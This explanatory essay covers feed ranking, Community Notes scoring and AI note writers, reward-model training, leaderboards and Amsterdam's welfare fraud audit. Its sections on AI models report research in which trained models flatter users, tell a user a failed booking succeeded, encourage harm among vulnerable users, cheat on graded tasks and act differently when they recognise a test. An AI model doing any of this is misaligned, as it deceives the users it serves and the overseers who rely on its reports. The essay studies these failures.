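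### Why the Facebook studies found so little

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. These users saw different political content and spent less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. In related experiments, researchers reduced posts from like-minded sources or removed reshared posts, and also found little change in attitudes.

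These findings seem to conflict with the results from X, but Gauthier and colleagues reproduced Meta's result. Meta's participants had used the ranked feed for years before researchers turned it off, and when Gauthier and colleagues turned it off for similar users, they also found no effect. They suggest that people keep the accounts and opinions they have already picked up. This is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently to ranking from people who had not. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded differences, but could not adjust for traits such as a desire for control.

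Results also depend on which outcome is measured, because a person's party and their dislike of the other party are harder to shift in a few weeks than an opinion about a current investigation. Neither turning off Facebook's ranking nor turning on X's measurably changed polarisation. Piccardi's experiment did change it, but it targeted hostile posts directly, whereas a chronological feed removes some hostile posts and adds others.

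None of these experiments can show what would happen if everyone's feed changed. When a few thousand people switch to a chronological feed, politicians and publishers still write for the millions who still use the ranked one. If ranking does most of its harm by changing what people post, an experiment on individual readers will miss much of that harm.

### A score that rewards agreement between opponents

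X also uses a score that is not designed to maximise engagement. In its Community Notes programme, which began as a pilot in 2021, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. If a note's score is high enough, X shows the note to everyone who sees the post.

The score is not an average of the ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula that the software uses to predict each rating:

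rating = μ + i_user + i_note + f_user·f_note

- **μ** is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- **i_user** is how generous this rater is.
- **f_user·f_note** is how well the note suits the rater's viewpoint. It is positive when f_user and f_note have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.
- **i_note** is the support that remains after accounting for everything else, and serves as the note's score.

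The software infers the viewpoints from how people tend to agree or disagree in their ratings, without anyone defining them in advance. On X, these viewpoints closely match political leaning, with negative numbers for the left and positive ones for the right.

Suppose μ is 0.4, all raters are equally generous (i_user = 0), and f_user is −1 for left-leaning raters and +1 for right-leaning ones. Each rater rates a note as helpful or not helpful.

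| | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left-leaning raters who call it helpful | 90 of 90 | 40 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who call it helpful | 0 of 10 | 40 of 50 |
| All raters who call it helpful | 90% | 80% |
| f_note | −0.5 | 0 |
| i_note | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Note A has the higher average, but viewpoint explains nearly all of its support. The formula predicts 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5 = 1 for the left and 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0 for the right, which matches their ratings. Another 900 left-leaning raters who liked it would not raise its i_note. Support for Note B does not depend on viewpoint, so all of its support above the general tendency counts towards its score.

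The real software estimates all of these numbers together and pulls them towards zero unless there are enough ratings to justify larger values. A new note therefore starts with a low score and in practice needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

The formula makes it hard for one side to promote a note by voting together, but blocking a note is easier. If 20 of the right-leaning raters who liked Note B agreed to call it unhelpful, right-leaning support would drop from 80% to 40% and i_note from 0.4 to 0.2. A group could also pose as its opponents by first copying how they rate other notes. Both are weaknesses in the simplified formula, which doesn't show whether anyone exploits them. X publishes the ratings, so outsiders can look for accounts that vote together.

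Agreement between opponents is also only a proxy for accuracy. One side's dislike may keep an accurate note hidden, and a false note may appear if both sides find it convincing.

The evidence on the accuracy of Community Notes and their effect on the spread of posts is encouraging. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of COVID-19 vaccine notes that found 97% of them entirely accurate. Another study found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and a third found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. The 97% figure may not hold for topics where good sources are harder to find, such as breaking news.

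Notes often come late, though, because someone has to research and write them and enough people have to rate them. If a post has already received 80% of the reposts it would get without a note, a 46% cut in the rest reduces the total by only about 9%.

### Notes written by AI

X has allowed AI systems to propose notes since September 2025, but only people can rate notes. Anyone can apply to run an AI writer, which must first pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes, such as a check that at least 95% have working links. By June 2026, 65 accounts had begun this process, 32 had published notes and 19 were still active.

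X then limits how many notes each writer may publish a day according to its "hit rate", the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they find unhelpful. A writer with 100 notes, of which 15 are helpful and 5 unhelpful, has a hit rate of 10% and may publish 50 notes a day. At 20% the limit rises to 500, which gives writers a strong reason to learn what raters like.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. The AI notes earned helpful status 13% of the time, compared with 18% for the human notes. But the AI often started later, because X gave it access to a post only after enough users had flagged it. The typical AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the typical human note, and notes with few ratings get lower scores.

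In individual ratings, however, politically neutral raters gave AI notes about 0.10 more than human notes on the scale from 0 to 1. The advantage was similar among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, and AI notes again scored slightly higher (0.21 compared with 0.18). The difference in how many notes would then have earned helpful status was not statistically significant.

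The largest AI writer belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs X. Miller and colleagues, who work there, report that in June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those that earned helpful status, while using only 22% of raters' ratings. When it and another writer both proposed notes on a post, its note came first 60% of the time. Across the programme, helpful notes per day rose 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

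The writer uses so few ratings partly because it predicts which notes will fail and deletes them, sometimes after only three ratings. This saves volunteers' time but gives the first raters a lot of influence. If 70% of people would find a note helpful, there is about a 3% chance that none of the first three raters will. Early bad luck can then permanently remove a good note, much as it can leave a good song or seller unnoticed.

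AI notes have not made human writers redundant. Among posts with a helpful note, 30% had no AI proposal, and people did well on fast-moving topics. Another 42% had only AI notes. Miller and colleagues infer that people saw the AI note and were satisfied with it. But some writers may never have seen the post, or may have stopped writing notes because the AI usually wrote one first.

Li and colleagues had proposed training AI writers on the community's ratings. A second model would learn to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate a note. The software would calculate the expected i_note from those predictions, and the writer would be rewarded for raising it. One of the models in SpaceXAI's writer has already been specially trained on what people found helpful in the past, but Miller and colleagues do not say whether it was trained in exactly this way.

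Li and colleagues warned that such training could lead to "helpfulness hacking", in which a writer learns to produce notes that are persuasive but wrong. It could also make notes bland, since an inoffensive style is a safe way to please both sides. Human raters would be the main safeguard, but they may not have time to check a polished note that cites several sources.

The results from June 2026 do not show whether this is happening, because Miller and colleagues measured ratings, views and speed, but not whether the notes were accurate. A false note that convinced both sides would have counted as a success. Finding such notes would require checking a random sample against the facts, as researchers did for the vaccine notes.

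## AI models trained to win approval

Training a language model on ratings moves it towards whatever scores well. Companies train chatbots and at least one of the AI note writers on X this way. A driver who wants more stars, by contrast, has to work out what passengers like, and may decide that some of it is not worth doing.

### How ratings become behaviour

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers, and finally on judgments of answers it has written itself. A common version of this last stage has three steps:

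1. People read two answers to the same question and choose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a number that predicts these choices.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and software adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Training needs far more ratings than people could give, so the reward model stands in for them. It usually assumes that a person's choice between answers A and B depends on the difference between their rewards, r_A and r_B:

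P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

With equal rewards, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. A reward 1 point higher raises A's chance to 73%, and 3 points higher raises it to 95%. The formula has no term for truth or the user's interests, so these shape the reward model only if they affect what raters choose.

Suppose a question contains a mistaken belief, and the model can either correct it or agree with it. If 60% of raters spot the mistake and choose the correction, while the rest choose the agreeable answer, the correction's reward is about 0.4 points higher. If only 40% spot it, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by the same amount. Training only for the highest reward would then make the model agree almost every time, even though 40% of raters preferred the correction. Developers usually limit this by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting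 point.

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of accuracy. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematics and medical questions and found sycophancy in 58% of cases. This figure overstates the harm because it includes cases where the model gave way to the user and changed a wrong answer to a right one.

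### Moloch's Bargain

Raters can also reward a persuasive falsehood. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when models compete for an audience. (The title alludes to an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles.

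For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and picked one. In "rejection fine-tuning", El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. In "text feedback", they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against the originals on new material, and GPT-4o checked the messages for harmful content.

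El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% rise in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

However, nobody bought anything or voted. "Sales" here means the number of percentage points by which the trained model's share of wins exceeded 50%. The sales and election pairs also combine results from different training runs. The table lists each model's results together.

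| Task, model and training | Contests won | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after | Relative change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% | +5.7% |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% | +22.3% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
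| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

"Harmful" means misrepresentation in the sales rows and disinformation in the others. The large percentages are increases from small numbers. For example, the 188.6% increase is a rise from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. The increase appeared again each time El and Zou repeated the check. Some of the falsehoods were minor, however. In one example, the article said a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the post said 80.

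The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing amounts to three or four extra pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the check three times, and the trained and untrained models had the same rate in two of the runs. The increase is therefore weak evidence on its own, although misrepresentation rose on average for both models under both training methods.

Deception and success did not always rise together. Rejection fine-tuning made Qwen's sales pitches more deceptive, but they won hardly any more contests, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate. Harm rose in nine of the ten averages that El and Zou report for these audiences.

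El and Zou then repeated the experiments with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populist rhetoric rose again in every case, but election disinformation did not change on average. The rise in populism is the most consistent result, partly because populism was common to begin with (about 27% of Qwen's campaign statements before training and 30% afterwards). They count it as harmful because it oversimplifies and divides, but a populist statement can honestly reflect a candidate's beliefs.

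The simulated audience may also have rewarded a style that scores well with language models but not with people. To check this, El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions. The participants preferred the sales-trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is close to the simulated result. El and Zou did no such test for elections or social media.

The participants also never received the products. One trained model invented a silicone watch case, a lie that a real buyer could discover and report in a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications this way. Their simulations are most realistic where people judge a message before they can check it, which includes much of politics and most ratings of chatbot answers.

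### Learning whom to manipulate

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, but a chatbot's users reveal a lot about themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on feedback from simulated users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model towards answers that got a thumbs up and away from those that got a thumbs down, then began another round.

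In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users gave poor ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users in a therapy-like session wanted support for harmful plans. The model had safety training and behaved well at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging drug use and violence.

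All the users in these experiments rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some of the therapy users easy to manipulate. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else suitable advice.

Training favours encouraging vulnerable users instead of giving them good advice, because this raises the average rating. Suppose 98% of users give 1 point for good advice and nothing for encouragement, and the other 2%, who are vulnerable, do the reverse. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.98 points. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises the average to 1.00, and the ratings include no penalty to offset this small gain.

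Such behaviour is also hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. The model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language as it did before training.

The simulated users' descriptions made vulnerability fairly easy to detect, for example by calling a user gullible, but the result did not depend on that exact wording. Harmful behaviour also emerged in larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues did not test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically doubtful in settings like these. The experiments show that this kind of training can teach a model to target people, but not how often this happens in commercial products.

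### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, adding a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model, which the company finished releasing on 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

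OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A candid answer might score 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.8. If the user ratings make up 30% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering one wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Even if each signal looks reasonable by itself, the way they are weighted can change which answer wins.

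OpenAI's pre-release tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the users' ratings and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

The company then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block a release for bad behaviour even when user trials looked good, and would sometimes let volunteers try a new version early.

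OpenAI published this account four days after the withdrawal began and described its explanation as an early assessment. It does not report retraining the model without the thumbs signal, so how much the signal contributed is unknown. If the account is right, OpenAI resembles Mark in Korinek and Balwit's first story, who is dismayed by what his system does. The flattery was obvious enough to cause alarm within days, but a milder increase might have looked like an improvement on every measure OpenAI was then using.

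### Leaderboards

Models also have a public reputation, and developers compete to improve it. Much of it comes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where anyone can ask a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores using the same kind of formula as reward models, but on a different scale. A model that scores 100 points higher than another should beat it about 64% of the time.

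*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model on Arena before choosing which to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Arena's leaderboard.

Choosing the highest score rewards luck as well as quality. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the difference was within the margin of error, roughly 20 points either way for each copy. But a developer who can discard the lower score still benefits from that error.

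The two sides disagreed about how much testing multiple versions raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues simulated the practice and reported a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical response, objects that these results depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely scores vary. In Arena's own simulation, testing 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each raised the score by about 11 points.

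A rough check puts the benefit of luck between the two figures. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a typical error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That is equivalent to about 3 extra wins in every 100 contests. With more votes per copy, the benefit would be closer to Arena's figure. It also shrinks as new votes arrive, falling by about half once the winning copy has doubled its votes.

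The versions a developer tests usually differ, though. Arena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This argument is good if voters prefer the more useful model, but flattery can also sway them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly available version separately.

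Developers can also train on the questions that Arena's visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard. The training brought limited benefits on other tasks, which suggests the model had mostly learned to do well on the kind of question Arena's visitors ask.

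Arena denied favouring large companies. It said any developer could test several versions if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. It also promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions at once, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until it received 2,000 fresh votes. A developer that tests exactly 10 avoids the label and, under the assumptions above, can still expect to gain about 15 points from luck.

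Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, but Arena's planned changes did not include this. Willison considered it the most important issue, because outsiders could also use the discarded scores to see how reliably a company builds good models.

### Flattery and cheating in 2026

Newer models seem to flatter less. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports on 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT, using GPT-4o and GPT-5. In the ordinary chat interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and less likely to reinforce delusions. But results differed greatly between the chat interface and the API, the connection through which other software uses a model. Automated tests nearly always use the API, so their results may not reflect what ordinary users experience.

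In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" answers, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. A test that only counted flattery would have missed this increase, and a model could pass such a test by being needlessly negative.

Averages can also hide differences between topics. An Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison, found sycophancy in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. On these subjects, the user often has strong feelings and the model has only the user's account.

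When software grades a model's work, flattery doesn't help, but cheating can raise the score. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the limits of a task or does something the rules forbid. It found frontier models cheating without being prompted to. AISI used an AI monitor to search records of the models' reasoning and actions for cheating, and it treats the resulting figures as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

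NIST, the American standards agency, reviewed old test records and found AI agents that had solved tasks using information they should not have had. People confirmed each case it reported. A high score achieved this way is weak evidence of how well the agent would work where the answer isn't available.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", meaning that a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI warns there that finding no failures in its tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

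Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during simulated conversations. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an AI judge concluded in 43% of cases that treating the situation as a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to trust low rates of bad behaviour in such tests.

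### Better raters, later ratings and written rules

One remedy is to ask for ratings later. A user who has just read that a flight is booked may give a thumbs up, but would give a thumbs down after arriving at the airport without a ticket. In its first statement, reproduced in a post on its forum titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The failed update and the booking experiment both support delaying ratings, but neither tested it.

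Delaying feedback also has drawbacks. Fewer people would respond, and other events would have affected their opinions by then. Training on what users think a month later would also reward a model for influencing them over that month. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. However, the training was unstable, and they expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

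Expert raters can notice problems in responses that ordinary users enjoy, as some of OpenAI's testers did, though that is only one case and their concern was vague. Experts and paid raters can also be fooled. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. However, the model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn tricks that work on the average rater but can't target a particular person's weaknesses, as it can with users.

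Written principles have a mixed record. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, and El and Zou's models had instructions to be truthful, but in both cases training still rewarded something else. Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, and Sonnet 5 followed it better than Sonnet 4.6 and was less sycophantic. The two models also differ in other ways, so this does not show that the constitution reduced the sycophancy.

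Developers can also use principles to decide which ratings a model learns from. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data, and one version of this filter used a list of principles similar to a constitution. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was consistently best. In the booking experiment, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather. This was harder for the filter to recognise as harmful.

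They also tried mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful, although the added examples improved its scores on standard safety tests.

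## What a fairness audit found in Amsterdam's welfare fraud score

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city put it through a fairness audit, a structured check of whether a system's scores, errors or consequences differ between groups without good reason. The model failed at first and passed after a correction, but a different bias appeared when the city tried it on real applicants.

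The Dutch national government used risk-profiling software to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes how Amsterdam tried to do better.

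### What the city wanted

Until 2007, Amsterdam visited every welfare applicant at home. Later, caseworkers read the applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and sometimes visit them unannounced. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong, and they could delay payments.

The city wanted Smart Check to send fewer people to the investigators and to find errors in more of the cases it sent. It projected that this would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was not to catch as many fraudsters as possible. People who receive too much in benefits have to pay it back, so an early check can protect them from debt.

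The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnic background. They chose a type of model that shows how much each fact adds to the score. If an applicant scored above 0.56, an employee used a checklist to decide whether an investigator should look further.

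Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it predicted whether earlier staff would have considered a case worth investigating. That judgement was a proxy for whether the application had a real problem, and the city admitted that the labels were partly subjective. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* states that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the old process flagged about 7% of people.

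### Measuring errors by group

An auditor first sorts each group's members by whether the model flagged them and whether they needed investigating. The table shows the measures based on these counts, with results for Smart Check's first version. The true positive rates are calculated from Lighthouse's other figures.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selection rate | Everyone flagged ÷ everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
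| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| True positive rate | Rightly flagged ÷ everyone who needed investigation | 44% | 59% |
| Precision | Rightly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the model was far more likely to flag those who were not Dutch. Its flags were wrong more often for Dutch applicants, however, so an auditor who looked only at precision, the share of flags that were correct, would have concluded that the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants.

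The city chose to equalise the false positive share, the proportion of each whole group that is wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It saw precision as more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups. This choice is reasonable, but the measure does not account for how many people in each group needed no investigation. In these data, that was about 40% of non-Dutch applicants and 53% of Dutch applicants. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each whole group, the false positive shares would be equal, but an applicant who needed no investigation would have a 37% chance of being flagged if non-Dutch and a 28% chance if Dutch.

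### Why the measures conflict

In a hypothetical example, two groups each have 1,000 applicants, with more real problems in group A than in group B. In each group, the model catches 60% of the problems, and half of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Need investigating | 200 | 100 |
| Rightly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Wrongly flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Need no investigation | 800 | 900 |
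| Selection rate | 24% | 12% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 6.7% |

The true positive rate and precision are the same in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. To match group B's false positive rate, the model could wrongly flag only 53 people in group A. If it still caught 120 real cases there, its precision would be 69% in group A and 50% in group B, so a flag would no longer be equally reliable in both groups.

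If b is the share of a group that needs investigating, then

false positive rate = true positive rate × b/(1−b) × (1−precision)/precision.

When the true positive rate and precision are equal across groups, only b/(1−b) can differ. It is 0.25 in group A and 0.11 in group B, which produces the gap. All three measures can be equal only if the groups have the same b or the model never flags anyone wrongly. (A model that catches nobody is a useless exception.)

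Better predictions can narrow the gaps between the groups, though they cannot close all of them while the model still makes mistakes. If precision rose to 80% in both groups and the model still caught 60% of real cases, the false positive rates would fall to 3.8% and 1.7%. The gap between those rates would shrink from 8.3 percentage points to 2.1, with precision still equal. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it describes a game of whack-a-mole in which reducing bias by one measure always increases it by another.

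The value of b also depends on the investigators. If they search group A's bank records more thoroughly than the other group's, they will find more problems there even if both groups are equally careful with their applications.

Rathenau Instituut's *Non-discriminatie bij algoritmes* (2022), a technology research institute's message to the Dutch parliament, argues that choosing between such measures is political because it depends on one's idea of fairness. Politicians therefore need the choice explained clearly so they can debate it.

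The Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, reaches a similar conclusion in its guidance, *Onderzoek kwantitatieve methoden om algoritmische discriminatie te meten en te voorkomen* (2026). The institute asks auditors to decide which outcome is a disadvantage, which groups it might affect, whom to compare them with and how large a difference calls for action, for which there is no general threshold. Once auditors find a difference, they still have to ask whether what causes it serves a legitimate aim and is suitable, necessary and proportionate.

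### A correction and a reversal

The city tested the first version of the score in May 2022. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they introduce such a system. The caseworkers' errors fell more often on women and Dutch people.

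To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 Western applicants, 40 of whom needed investigating, and 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of whom did. If each of the 40 counts as 1.25 cases and each of the 60 as 0.83, both groups have the equivalent of 50 cases that needed investigating. Swapping the two weights for the remaining applicants gives both groups the equivalent of 50 cases that didn't. Facts that merely hint at a person's nationality then no longer help the model predict who needs investigating.

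The city had tried to correct only the bias related to nationality. In testing after the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

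The live pilot began in spring 2023. Çapkurt (2025) reports in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, an article on legal protection against risk profiling, that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408. This time the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose half the applicants were women and half of the 408 flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean about 112 wrongly flagged women and 92 wrongly flagged men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men, a gap at least that large would appear about 13% of the time. The applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier test. Lighthouse could not establish why the bias by nationality had reversed.

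Accounts differ on how effective Smart Check was. Lighthouse found that it mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding real problems. According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse points out that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications, the city could have fairly compared both accuracy and bias.

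### The Participation Council's objections

Before any of these tests, the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, had advised the city to end Smart Check. The council first heard about the project in autumn 2021 and gave its advice in March 2022. It objected to risk factors such as year of birth, the amount of personal data involved and the lack of democratic control. The city removed age and some other variables but continued the project.

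The Council also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. If a system screened 1,000 applications at that rate, caught 60% of the 30 frauds and wrongly flagged 10% of the other applicants, it would find 18 frauds and flag 97 honest people. Smart Check screened for mistakes as well as fraud, and mistakes are more common, so a larger share of its flags would have been correct. But an honest mistake is a weaker reason than fraud for an unannounced home visit.

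Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, saying the city could not rule out bias "with certainty". The city council agreed the following April. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Çapkurt objects that nobody can ever rule out bias with certainty, and that the question is how much bias is acceptable and how to reduce the undesirable kinds.

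The city went back to caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found this hard to accept, because the old process had some of the same problems. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the Council had always called the old process discriminatory.

### What a single audit misses

An audit compares the model's flags with the outcomes known at the time, but the flags also affect which outcomes become known. If the city investigates only the people the model flags, the dishonest applicants it misses look the same as honest ones in the data, and the true positive rate is overestimated.

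This can create a feedback loop even when two groups behave identically. Suppose 10% of applications in each of two districts contain errors, but the first district received 60% of last year's checks, so 60% of the errors that investigators found were there. A model that favours districts with more known errors might give four times as many checks to a district with twice as many known errors. The first district would then receive 69% of checks the next year, 84% the year after and 96% the year after that. An audit based on known errors would appear to confirm that the first district had more errors.

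For this reason, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023) advised Dutch municipalities to combine several ways of choosing people for re-examination, including random selection. In a group where 10% of applications contain errors, 400 random checks would estimate the error rate to within about 3 percentage points, but they would also put about 360 people with error-free applications through an investigation. The checks should therefore be as light as possible.

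An audit of applicants also leaves out people who never apply. If fear of investigation keeps 100 eligible people from applying, the model can treat all remaining applicants equally and still have done harm. Other effects take time to appear. For example, a fair lending rule can lower the scores of borrowers who default, and people on social media can learn what a feed rewards.

### Seven further checks

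Most of these problems require records that a standard bias test does not use.

| What to check | Data and access an auditor needs |
| --- | --- |
| Who supplied the judgments, and with what bias | Original case files and labels, a code for each judge, and permission to have others judge the files again |
| How small score gaps become large consequences | All scores and cutoffs, with a log of who received each score and what they did |
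| Whether the proxy still tracks its target | Later outcomes for a random sample, including people the model did not flag |
| Who can afford to game the score | The formula, earlier versions of each person's data, and income or use of paid advice |
| Whether low scorers can recover | Records that follow the same people for years, across every office that uses the score |
| Whether appeals succeed | Notices, appeals and results by group, and contact with people who did not appeal |
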